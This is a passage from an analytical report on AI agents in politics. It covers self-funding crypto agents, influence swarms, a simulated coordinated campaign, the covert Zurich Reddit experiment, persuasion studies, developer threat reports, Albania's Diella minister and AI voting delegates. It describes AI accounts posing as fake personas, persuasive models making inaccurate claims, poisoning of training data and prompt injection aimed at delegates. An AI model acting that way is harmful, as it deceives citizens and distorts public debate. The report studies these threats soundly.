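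Yun's figures come from a sales pitch and could be invented, but an agent with real customers would have little reason to claim it had none. The plea does not show that the agent feared being shut down. The budget appears to be a platform rule, and a model told that it must earn money to continue can easily write a touching letter about it.

The evidence of success is not much stronger. Qu and colleagues cite a LinkedIn post by a developer whose agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. This is about $28 a day, more than twice the $12 in the example above, but the figure covers only one week and excludes costs. Qu and colleagues also find that most crypto agents depend on issuing memecoins, so a change in one platform's rules could end the agents' income.

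Many crypto projects advertise agents that trade for profit. According to The Defiant's *IC3 Paper Finds Most AI Agent Platforms Show No Evidence of Autonomous*, a separate IC3 study covered more than 1,900 such projects and found no clear evidence on most platforms that agents were trading autonomously. The projects' tokens were together worth more than $3 billion. People who held them had lost $191.7 million overall, and the top 1 percent had taken 81.4 percent of the gains. Much of the money in this market therefore seems to come from people betting on the idea of autonomous agents, as it did with GOAT.

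As of late 2026, there is little evidence that any agent has supported itself for long by selling something useful. But an agent that earns nothing can keep running after its operator loses interest if someone has given it enough money. At a running cost of $12 a day, a gift the size of Andreessen's would last more than 11 years, provided the coins kept their value. Even the agent with $500 could run for 100 days. During that time it could keep writing to strangers and making payments, and it would remain unclear who was legally responsible for it.

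## AI accounts in political argument

A political campaign can gain a great deal from fake accounts, because people judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it. Campaigns used such accounts long before language models existed, but AI agents could make them harder to recognise and let a few people run thousands of them.

### From copied posts to swarms

Older political bots mostly repeated the same messages. An operator wrote a message, scheduled it on many accounts and had them share one another's posts, so that a platform's ranking program would treat the topic as popular. The repetition also made the bots easier to detect, because hundreds of unconnected people rarely post the same words at the same moment.

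In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) describe a newer kind of operation, the malicious AI swarm. They define it as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal in different voices, adapt to people's reactions as they arrive, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. One account might pose as a retired nurse who remembers last month's argument about waiting times, and another as a student who reaches the same conclusion in slang. Other accounts can repeat an argument in their own words if it attracts replies, or drop it if it fails.

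AI accounts need an audience to learn which messages work. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that a swarm with enough feedback could run "millions of micro-A/B tests", each comparing two versions of a message. If 2 percent of readers responded to one version and 2.2 percent to the other, an operator would need roughly 80,000 views of each to detect the difference reliably, so agents with few readers would learn very slowly, however fast they wrote.

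The main harm Schroeder and colleagues foresee is false consensus. Averaging many people's judgements works well only if the judgements are independent. Suppose 100 people, each with one account, estimate the cost of a new hospital, and each is typically wrong by £20 million in a random direction. Their average will typically be wrong by about £2 million. Now suppose one operator controls 50 of the accounts and gives the same estimate through all of them, while readers still think they are hearing from 100 people. Even if that estimate is as honest as anyone else's, the typical error of the average rises to about £10 million.

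A swarm could also give each community its own version of events, written the way its members talk and appealing to their grievances, so that different groups had fewer facts in common. Both effects are projections, and Schroeder and colleagues say they would depend on how platforms rank and moderate posts.

There is more evidence for a third mechanism, "LLM grooming", which means filling the web with text so that future language models will learn from it. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network copies articles across hundreds of web domains that are awkward to use and have few human visitors, which suggests that its operators are targeting the programs that collect training data. If a model is trained on this text, a chatbot could repeat a false claim to someone who never saw the campaign. The network is good evidence that people are trying this but weaker evidence that it works, because developers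 can filter out copied pages before training.

### A simulated campaign

In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents would coordinate without a person directing each step. They built a small imitation of X with 50 agents, all running on Meta's Llama 3.3 model. Ten campaign agents had to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that only they knew at the start. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles drawn from real Twitter accounts active during the 2020 US election. Half of these users leaned towards the campaign's side and half against it.

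The researchers compared three conditions and ran each one three times, for 50 rounds. In the first, campaign agents knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they met privately every five rounds to review their results and propose tactics, and a separate agent combined the proposals into a shared plan.

| Measure | Goal only | Teammates known | Group planning |
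|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign agents' re-shares that went to teammates | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Similarity of campaign agents' posts (1 = same meaning) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Overlap in what campaign agents re-shared | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Re-shares by ordinary agents, per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Comments by ordinary agents, per campaign post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

The agents got most of the benefit of planning together just from knowing who their teammates were. Orlando and colleagues conclude that a swarm may not need a central command, and that a swarm without one would be harder to dismantle. They also found that coordination brought more re-shares, but not more comments or a more varied audience.

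The agents had more direction than this conclusion suggests. The paper's main text describes them as having no explicit guidelines for coordination, but according to the appendix, the prompt in the second condition added "explicit instructions for coordination". The first condition is therefore the better test of spontaneous teamwork. Campaign agents in that condition still sent 82 percent of their re-shares to teammates, compared with about 18 percent if they had chosen accounts at random. However, they could probably recognise one another by the hashtag, which they had been assigned to spread.

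The simulation is also weak evidence of how voters would respond, because the ordinary users were copies of Llama, the same model that played the campaigners. Their use of the hashtag need not even mean that they agreed with it. The campaign agents were also poorly disguised. Their posts had a similarity of about 0.9, compared with about 0.62 for ordinary agents, and detection software looks for this kind of pattern. A swarm of the kind Schroeder and colleagues describe would have to coordinate while writing posts that were much less alike.

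### The covert experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI comments on unwitting users of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, dates the project from November 2024 to March 2025. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, bots made more than a thousand comments, and some claimed to be a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

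PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment* reports that the researchers found the AI comments three to six times as persuasive as human ones. This does not isolate the model's skill at arguing, because an invented survivor of sexual assault can claim an authority that an honest commenter may not have. Willison also notes that human researchers reviewed the comments before posting them, so they could hold back weak ones. The experiment did not test agents acting alone, because people set the goal and approved each comment.

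Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit* reports that Reddit's automatic spam filters eventually shadowbanned 21 of the experiment's 34 accounts, hiding their posts without telling the account holders. That leaves 13, which is the number of accounts the researchers disclosed, according to heise online's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit*. Despite these bans, the forum's moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers emailed them.

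In that email, quoted in eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*, the researchers apologised for breaking the forum's ban on AI comments. They argued that the subject was important enough to justify the study "even if it meant disobeying the rules". A university ethics committee had approved the project, and the researchers thought it impractical to ask for consent in advance. The moderators replied that people had not come to the forum to debate with AI or take part in an experiment, and that OpenAI had studied persuasion using an archive of the forum, without experimenting on anyone who had not agreed to it.

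The researchers had a reason not to rely on an archive, which cannot show how people respond to a hidden AI in a live argument. But they did not need to invent a history of sexual assault to study this. Researchers in later experiments also obtained consent without revealing whether a participant was talking to a person or an AI.

The university stood by its approval of the study but gave the principal investigator a warning, according to *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (Retraction Watch, 2025). Reddit's chief lawyer, Ben Lee, called the project an "improper and highly unethical experiment", and the company announced formal legal demands (404 Media, *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). The researchers then decided not to publish, the university told Engadget (*Researchers secretly experimented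 on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*, 2025). As a result, other researchers cannot properly examine the paper that produced the best-known figure for covert AI persuasion.

### How far a conversation moves people

Experiments with consenting participants measure persuasion more reliably. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinion by 9.4 points in the average condition.

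The most effective of eight strategies was to supply a lot of facts and evidence. Models told to do this moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Giving the model personal details about the participant added less than half a point on average. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. This is some evidence against the fear that swarms will persuade people mainly by tailoring arguments to each person. A convincing persona might still help an account gain a community's trust, but neither experiment tested this.

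The models became less accurate as they became more persuasive. Overall, 81 percent of their claims were accurate. For a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 62 percent when the researchers told it to concentrate on information and 78 percent under other instructions. The combination of model, training and instructions that the researchers expected to persuade best moved people 15.9 points, and almost 30 percent of its claims were inaccurate.

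This persuasive power does not seem to have come from false claims. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it produced more inaccurate claims but did not persuade more people. More likely, the inaccuracies arose because a model told to supply many facts runs out of good ones. A campaign could therefore spread a great deal of false information without telling the model to do so.

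Lin and colleagues studied choices between candidates, which are harder to change than opinions about policies. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. Support for the favoured candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points out of 100. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report that the pro-Harris model shifted likely Trump voters by 3.9 points. Vargiu and Nai put the usual effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. In a separate test on a Massachusetts ballot proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effect was more than 10 points.

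Lin and colleagues also found that models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones. This held across several countries and models, although all of the models were instructed to stick to facts.

### When people do not know it is AI

Participants in Lin and colleagues' experiment knew that an AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). The consent form in the large British study said that the conversation might be with an AI model. Neither experiment therefore reproduced the situation of someone arguing with an undisclosed AI account.

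*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders. Its 6,923 participants agreed to talk to a partner but did not learn whether it was a person or an AI. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters could choose the issues, prepare for hours and earn cash prizes. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI models moved it by 4.6 points more than they did. In another test, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a conversation on an unrelated topic, talking to Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average gift by about 21 pence, and talking to professional fundraisers increased it by about 7 pence.

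| Experiment | What people knew about their partner | Immediate effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | It might be an AI | 9.4 points on average | 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month |
| Lin and colleagues, 2025 | It was an AI that would try to persuade them | 2 to 3 points | About a third remained after a month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | It could be a person or an AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |

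The figures come from different questions and populations, so the table cannot show that concealing that an account was an AI made it more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues cite other research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not reduce their effect. Hiding the AI may matter more for getting people to talk at all and for making one campaign look like many citizens.

The 2026 experiments suggest that on a forum where people write short comments, a covert AI account that behaves plausibly may lose most of AI's advantage over expert debaters. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Participants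 also rated the slower version as more human-like. Such an account would still argue about as well as a coached champion, at a tiny fraction of the cost.

### Attention is scarce

In all these experiments, the persuader had several minutes of a person's attention, which campaigns rarely get. Many participants were paid to take part. In the 2026 experiments, a typical conversation about policy lasted 14 minutes, and few people would spend that long talking to a stranger's account on X.

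If one voter in a hundred had a conversation as persuasive as those in the 2026 experiments, average opinion across all voters would move by very roughly 0.13 points out of 100, and about 0.02 points would remain several months later. Repeated conversations might add up to more, but the researchers have not yet tested that. A small shift could still decide a very close election, and a swarm could concentrate on the places where it would matter most.

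Experience with human-run campaigns supports the sceptics. Schroeder and colleagues report that 70 percent of the content from a Russian operation on Twitter in 2016 reached only one percent of users, with no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They attribute this to the limits of human labour, which AI could remove. Their argument is convincing about the labour of writing, but more writing does not create more readers, and if everyone can run a swarm of accounts, those accounts will also compete for attention.

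Schroeder and colleagues describe swarms of AI accounts that flood a politician, journalist or whistleblower with abuse adjusted to their replies. The abuse might drive the target out of public life even if nobody else reads it. An operator might even welcome being exposed, because people who know that bots are common may start to dismiss real opponents as bots.

### The campaigns that developers caught

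Developers' threat reports are among the best evidence of how political operators use AI, because a developer can see what people asked its models to do. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes ChatGPT accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel. The operators asked ChatGPT in Russian to write comments, mostly in English, and told it to hide any linguistic sign that the operators were Russian.

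Most of the deception did not come from the model. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, some credited to the wrong academics. Typical posts had few views, although several related Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed the campaign at the lower end of Category Three on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an influence campaign spreads. Category Three means activity on several platforms with some signs of reaching real audiences. People set the goal and ordered the comments, and OpenAI could stop only their use of ChatGPT.

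Chinese campaigns showed a similar pattern. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators of Chinese origin who tried to exploit local worries about data centres and energy prices, and reports no evidence that they reached a meaningful audience. A connected campaign, called "Tech and Tariffs", falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* rates it only Category One, meaning activity on a single platform without any breakout. OpenAI had an interest in how the public saw these campaigns, because they targeted the company and it builds data centres, but that might tempt it more to exaggerate their reach than to play it down.

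A campaign with low reach can still have substantial resources behind it. In February 2026, OpenAI disclosed that ChatGPT had refused to help a user connected with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations*, 2026). The same user had asked it to edit status reports on other covert operations, and OpenAI took these reports as signs of a "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained" effort. An organisation with such resources could still turn to another model or to its own staff.

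The closest known case to a swarm is an influence campaign that used Claude and more than 100 fake political personas. Software Plaza's *Claude AI exploited in global influence campaign using 100+ fake political personas* reports that a structured file recorded each persona's activity and changing political views, and that Claude kept the personas consistent across platforms and languages. Some personas responded with humour or sarcasm when people accused them of being bots. The operation therefore had lasting identities, memory and a presence on several platforms, which are three parts of Schroeder and colleagues' definition of a swarm. But it seems to have served clients, so people were still choosing its political aims.

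Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) cite reports that election campaigns now also use AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters. The reports include a company's case study of a Wisconsin Supreme Court election. The AI may choose each reply, but the campaign decides whom to contact and what to promote, and voters can hold the candidate responsible. People have even more control over an AI-made advertisement because they can watch it before they pay to show it.

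These reports cover only what investigators found. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, Anthropic's September 2026 report, says its cases were chosen for being notable and new and "aren't typical misuse". Such reports could overstate the problem, because developers may select the most striking cases, or understate it, because developers cannot see operators who run downloaded models on their own computers and a careful swarm would be less likely to get caught. The same Anthropic report describes hacking operations in which groups of agents did much of the work while people chose targets and reviewed the stolen data. Similar software could probably run political accounts, so known swarms may become more common.

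### What would count as an autonomous campaign

Showing that a campaign was autonomous would require evidence of how its accounts made decisions. The strongest evidence would be the operator's records, as it would have been for viral posts on Moltbook. The records would need to show that a timer or an incoming reply started each session, and that the agents chose their targets and changed their arguments over several weeks without new instructions. A model provider might hold similar records. A series of individual requests for comments, like those in the International Burke Institute case, would point to human direction.

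Without such records, investigators would have to rely on behaviour. They could look for accounts with separate histories that keep consistent personalities, respond to unexpected news at any hour and all drop an argument soon after it fails. Technical links, such as shared servers, would help show that one operator ran them. Each sign has an innocent or human explanation, since real activists also coordinate and a well-staffed office can work through the night. Schroeder and colleagues accept that swarms will be hard to distinguish from genuine grassroots movements with detectors. They propose giving independent researchers access to platform data and pooling evidence in an international "AI Influence Observatory".

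Counts of posts and followers would not show that a campaign influenced people, because a swarm can supply both itself. Researchers would need to find replies and re-shares from people outside the network, and ideally compare opinions in similar communities that did and did not see the campaign. There is no evidence that any of the exposed campaigns described here both ran autonomously and had a measurable effect on opinion. The lack of a confirmed case is only modestly reassuring, because the moderators of r/changemyview did not discover the Zurich accounts in four months of daily activity.

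## An AI minister and proposals for AI delegates

Some projects would give AI a role in governing. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced an AI minister called Diella, the Albanian word for sun. He promised that it would make public tenders, in which companies bid for government contracts, "100% incorruptible". Diella had started that January as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's website for public services.

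### What the decree says

The legal basis for Diella is one sentence in the decree of September 12, 2025, in which President Bajram Begaj appointed Rama prime minister. Euronews Albania's *President Begaj Decrees 16 Ministers of the Rama 4 Government* quotes Article 2, which gives the prime minister "responsibility for the establishment and functioning" of Diella. The decree therefore gives the software itself no powers. Three days later Begaj appointed 16 ministers, but not Diella. The president's office explained that Article 2 assigns a specific function to the prime minister, according to Euronews Albania's *How Will the Appointment of the ‘Virtual Minister’ Be Carried Out?*.

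Critics called the appointment unconstitutional. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) explains that, under Article 100 of the constitution, every cabinet member must be a natural person who can deliberate, vote and bear responsibility. The opposition politician Gazmend Bardhi said that the prime minister's "buffoonery" could not become a legal act of the state, India TV reports. When journalists asked Begaj whether the arrangement broke the constitution, he avoided calling it a ministerial post (CP24's *Albania's leader appoints AI-generated minister to tackle corruption* (2025)). The objection would be decisive if an AI system voted in cabinet, but it is weaker against the decree, which appoints only Rama.

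Rama is responsible for Diella, but responsibility below him is unclear. The lawyer Sokol Hazizaj told DW that Albanian law does not define who is accountable for an AI system's actions. If the system wrongly marked a company's bid as risky, the company could not challenge the decision without knowing which official had made it.

On September 18 Rama gave Diella the floor in parliament, and an avatar in traditional dress said on the chamber's screens, "I may not be human, but I am constitutional." Opposition members banged on their desks, and the speaker suspended the session after 25 minutes. The speech is weak evidence of what the system can do, because a person can give an avatar any script. Artan Fuga, a professor of communications, told DW that Diella had distracted the opposition from the government's programme and legitimacy.

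### What Diella does

A month after the announcement, DW found no evidence that Diella made decisions. Besmir Semanaj, an information technology specialist, called it "just a chatbot, not an autonomous system". The government had not disclosed Diella's code, its training data or who supervised it.

The German Council on Foreign Relations gave a much more favourable assessment that December. According to Charter97, the council's experts concluded that Diella had made procurement decisions more efficient and impartial. That is hard to reconcile with what Rama said nearly a year later. On November 17, 2026, he presented a new model of centralised procurement and said that the government was ready to start building its electronic system. The Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, the government's account of the event, says that Diella is still being prepared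 for this work and that humans will continue to make the decisions. If Diella had already been improving tenders, Rama would have had good reason to mention it.

Under the plans, Diella would assemble a file on each company from more than 40 public registers, so bidders would no longer have to collect certificates from different offices. Rama also said that Diella would supervise the drafting of technical specifications, the calculation of budget limits and the evaluation of bids. A person may still sign each contract, but someone who sees only the system's ranking of the bids may have little basis for disagreeing with it. The shop manager Luna had this kind of influence over human reviewers when it proposed a dismissal and kept the record they relied on.

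In the same speech, Rama said that contracts negotiated without open competition had fallen from 31 percent of procurement procedures in 2012 to 2.4 percent in the previous year. If these figures are right, Albania made most of this progress before Diella existed, through ordinary changes to its laws and procedures.

For now, Diella mainly helps people use e-Albania. Gazeta Telegraf's *Diella ju ndihmon hap pas hapi* reports that it guides them from finding a service to filling in the form, and that 19 services had become easier to use by early November 2026. Diella is still called a minister, though. The public broadcaster's report *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (Kalemi, 2026) used the title on the day Rama said that decisions would stay with people.

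### The agency that built it

ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports that Diella's first anniversary coincided with a corruption scandal at its developer, the National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI). Prosecutors accuse senior AKSHI officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. According to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), courts or prosecutors had ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets. The agency's director and deputy director faced charges, but as of August 2026 prosecutors had not indicted anyone. The suspect tenders did not include Diella's development. Separately, the actor Anila Bisha sued the government for allegedly using her face and voice for the avatar without permission,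 which the government denies.

The investigation exposes a weakness in the promise of an incorruptible minister. The *New York Times*, as carried by Alfapress, raises the question of whether someone could program such a system to ignore evidence of corruption or give it inaccurate data. The people who choose the software's data and settings might still take bribes. An official who wanted a particular company to win could write the technical specifications so that only that company qualified, and even an impartial system would then pick it. Automation could still help if it left a record that outside auditors could check. The government has said that Diella's decisions will be auditable, though IntelliNews reports that it has not fully explained how the system will oversee tenders.

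### A delegate for every citizen

Diella would serve the government, whereas *One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) proposes giving every citizen their own AI agent. Each agent would learn its owner's political views, moral intuitions and spending preferences, then read every legislative proposal and vote on it. Owners could decide how much freedom to give their agents and could vote themselves whenever they wanted. Lavi compares the arrangement to hiring a lawyer, who represents a client's interests with expertise the client lacks.

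The aim is direct democracy, in which citizens decide on laws themselves. Lavi argues that modern societies are too large, and their laws too complex, for everyone to do this without help. If a parliament voted on 300 proposals a year and each took an hour to understand, a citizen would need 300 hours to understand them all, while an agent could read them in an afternoon.

Lavi assumes that developers will have solved bias and factual errors before anyone adopts the model, and concentrates on the problems that would remain. People who vote without bearing responsibility for the results may choose carelessly, so Lavi would keep separate procedures for constitutional questions. Anyone who manipulates the delegates' sources of information could also influence many votes at once, so Lavi suggests letting citizens choose the sources their delegates use.

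Lavi responds to privacy concerns by saying that armies and banks already protect valuable secrets online, and that people care less about political anonymity than they used to. The second answer is weak, because a secret ballot protects people from pressure by an employer or relative and makes votes hard to sell, since the buyer cannot check them. A delegate would have to hold a detailed profile of its owner's politics, which could reveal more than any single vote.

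Lavi considers power the most serious problem. Only people who already hold power could introduce such a system, and it would take that power from them. Lavi responds with a version of Pascal's wager, which holds that a small chance of an enormous benefit can justify a bet. The argument may justify research on delegates, but it gives no reason to think a government would adopt them fairly.

### When errors cancel out and when they don't

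The assumption that errors can be left for later matters a great deal. Suppose each delegate votes as its owner would have done with probability *a*, and a share *s* of citizens support a proposal. If errors are independent and equally likely on both sides, the expected share of delegates voting yes is

*s × a + (1 − s) × (1 − a)*

The first term counts supporters whose delegates vote correctly, and the second counts opponents whose delegates vote yes by mistake. With *a* = 0.75, a proposal with 70 percent support gets 0.70 × 0.75 + 0.30 × 0.25 = 60 percent of the vote, and one with 55 percent support gets 52.5 percent. Both keep a majority, though a smaller one. In an electorate of a million, chance would typically change the total by only about 430 votes, far too few to overturn the second proposal's lead of 50,000. In a club of 100 people, however, a proposal with 55 supporters would lose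 about a quarter of the time.

Errors in the same direction are more dangerous. Delegates that run on the same model may all misread a proposal in the same way. In every case in the table, delegates for an electorate of a million make 250,000 errors, so their overall accuracy is 75 percent.

| Citizens in favour | Yes turned into no | No turned into yes | Delegates voting yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700,000 | 175,000 | 75,000 | 600,000 (60%) |
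| 550,000 | 137,500 | 112,500 | 525,000 (52.5%) |
| 550,000 | 160,000 | 90,000 | 480,000 (48%) |

In the last row, the proposal loses although 55 percent of citizens support it. Only a small lean in the errors is needed for this. With independent errors, 55 percent of the mistakes hurt the proposal because it has more supporters to misrepresent. The proposal loses once that share passes 60 percent. At 60 percent, delegates are right for about 73 percent of supporters and 78 percent of opponents, a gap that few owners would notice from their own delegate's record. For a proposal with 70 percent support to lose, 90 percent of the errors would have to go against it.

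A recount would not reveal the problem, because every delegate's vote would be correctly recorded. A poll asking 2,000 randomly chosen citizens how they would have voted probably would reveal it, since such a poll is usually accurate to within about two points. Deliberate attacks could produce a much larger lean. Every delegate has to read the bill, so a prompt injection hidden in its text would reach them all. An injection that worked on a popular model could change a large share of the votes at once.

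### How well models predict political choices

The assumed accuracy of 75 percent is close to what an early experiment found. In *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024) built simple "digital twins" of individual citizens. Each model was based on a person's demographic details and some of their choices between pairs of policies, which came from the programmes of the two main candidates in Brazil's 2022 presidential election. In the first version of the study, the models predicted choices they had not been given with 69 to 76 percent accuracy. They were more accurate for liberal and college-educated participants than for others. On a question that divided people by education, such a gap could produce the result in the table's last row.

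Models can also lean towards particular parties, even when given information about a person's politics. *Vox Populi, Vox AI?* (von der Heyde, Haensch and Wenz, 2024) used GPT-3.5 to predict how individual Germans had voted in the 2017 federal election. The prompts included each person's demographic details, left-right ideology, party identification and views on immigration and income inequality. GPT-3.5 still predicted poorly and overestimated support for the Greens and the Left.

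Letting people describe themselves at length seems to help. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) gave a model transcripts of two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans and had it answer a general social survey as each of them. The model matched about 69 percent of their answers. When the same people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched about 81 percent of their own earlier answers, so the model reproduced their answers roughly 85 percent as well as they did themselves. Accuracy also differed less between racial and ideological groups when the model had the interviews than when it had only demographic details.

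Developers have replaced all these models, and newer ones given a long record of someone's views would probably predict better. At 90 percent accuracy, three quarters of the errors would have to count against a proposal with 55 percent support before it lost, but 60 percent of the errors would be enough for a proposal with 52 percent support. The changes in people's own answers are a different problem, because they mean that a delegate has no fixed opinion to match. Someone who has never thought about a fisheries bill may not have a view on it, and the delegate would then be making one up.

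### Low and unequal participation

Defenders of delegates can reply that existing votes misrepresent people too. Swiss referendums, probably the closest large-scale equivalent of Lavi's model, often draw fewer than half of eligible voters. In many countries, older, richer and better-educated people vote more than others.

Unequal turnout can flip a result just as biased delegates can. Suppose 550,000 citizens support a proposal and 450,000 oppose it, but only 35 percent of supporters vote, compared with 45 percent of opponents. The proposal loses by 202,500 votes to 192,500. Unbiased delegates with 75 percent accuracy would have passed it. A fair comparison would therefore set delegates against elections as they are, and someone who doesn't vote because they work two jobs may be better represented by an imperfect delegate.

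This is a good argument for helping people take part, but it does not show that delegates would make representation more equal. Someone with little time to vote will also have little time to instruct a delegate or correct its mistakes. Richer people might buy better delegates, as they might buy better shopping agents. A political bias in a model that many delegates share is also harder for a party to see or campaign against than low turnout, which is public and which the party can try to raise by persuading its supporters to vote next time.

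### What citizens cannot hand over

Lazar and Cuéllar (2025), in *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience*, accept that agents could help citizens a great deal by guiding them through complicated laws or benefits systems, warning them of attempts at manipulation, and helping them organise against a company or government that abuses its power. These benefits depend on democratic states supporting open and decentralised access to advanced models. If a few companies controlled the agents, those companies would gain influence over the citizens who relied on them.

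However, Lazar and Cuéllar argue that people cannot outsource three democratic functions without losing what makes them worthwhile. In a city's decision about a tram line, for example, agenda-setting is deciding to consider a tram in the first place, perhaps instead of more buses. Will-formation is the process in which residents hear from shopkeepers, commuters and people on the route, and sometimes change their minds. Definitive choice is the vote that settles the matter.

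Lavi's delegates would take over the vote and much of the thinking before it. Lavi does not explain who would write the proposals, and whoever wrote them would have a lot of power over a public that only answered yes or no. Even perfectly accurate delegates would not satisfy Lazar and Cuéllar, because delegates could correctly predict what residents would say about a tram without the residents ever listening to one another.

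Voters already leave most decisions to politicians, but politicians have to defend their choices in public, and their opponents have a reason to expose bad ones. Nobody has a similar reason to examine one citizen's AI delegate. Lavi's citizens could overrule their delegates at any time, whereas voters can only dismiss politicians. But that right would protect citizens only if they used it, and many would probably stop checking their delegates' decisions, just as people grow tired of approving an agent's commands.

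Some existing tools help groups deliberate but leave the opinions to people. On Polis, participants write short statements and mark whether they agree with other people's. The "Habermas Machine", an experimental system by Tessler and colleagues (2024), helps people with different views reach agreement. Lavi thinks these tools' dependence on human effort limits their scale, but by Lazar and Cuéllar's standard, the tools are valuable because of that effort. A delegate that read and explained bills but left its owner to vote would also meet most of Lazar and Cuéllar's concerns, though it would not save Lavi's busy citizen as much time.

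### An obedient bureaucracy

Lazar and Cuéllar also worry about governments using AI. With a perfectly obedient AI bureaucracy, they write, leaders could "wear the state like an exoskeleton" and avoid human checks on their power. A leader who wants to cancel opponents' permits or audit their businesses currently needs many officials to do it. Some may refuse, ask for a written order, tell a journalist or resign. Software that followed every instruction would remove these obstacles, even if the constitution and the courts stayed the same.

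The discretion that lets officials refuse illegal orders also lets corrupt ones sell contracts, which is why Rama's promise appealed to people. Automating routine checks could reduce bribery without much danger if independent auditors and courts could inspect the system and overturn its results. Article 2 puts Diella under the prime minister alone. That matters little while Diella helps people fill in forms, but it would matter much more if Diella evaluated bids or decided which companies to investigate.

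### Machine-written comments in public consultations

Citizens also influence government by commenting on proposed rules, and machines have been able to imitate their comments for years. Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, tested this in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions* (2019). Weiss trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on past comments about Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. A program then submitted 1,001 generated comments to a federal consultation on changes to Medicaid in Idaho, more than half of the 1,810 comments the government received. People asked to tell generated comments from human ones did no better than guessing. Weiss then told the agency which comments were fake so that it could disregard them.

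A person designed the experiment and chose its target, so it does not show an agent acting on its own initiative, but nobody had to approve each comment. GPT-2 was far weaker than the models people use today. A current agent could also find open consultations, read the proposed rules and respond to their details.

People can submit fake comments in bulk without a language model. The New York attorney general's *Fake Comments* (2021) found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments in a 2017 US consultation on internet regulation were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies was responsible for about 8.5 million of them, and a 19-year-old student on the other side of the debate submitted more than 7.7 million under invented names. Many of these comments repeated the same text, a sign of fakery that language models would remove.

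US agencies are supposed to weigh the arguments in comments and do not have to follow the majority, so a flood of similar opinions should not decide a rule. It can still waste officials' time and hide the few comments that contain new information, such as a nurse's account of how a rule would affect patients. It may also give politicians a false idea of what the public wants.

AI can also help people take part honestly. Someone who struggles to write in English might tell an agent what they think and ask it to draft a comment. That comment could look exactly like one an operator had invented, and a ban on AI-written text would block both. To tell them apart, an agency would have to check whether the person named on the comment exists and agreed to send it.

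## Rules on identity, proof of personhood and liability

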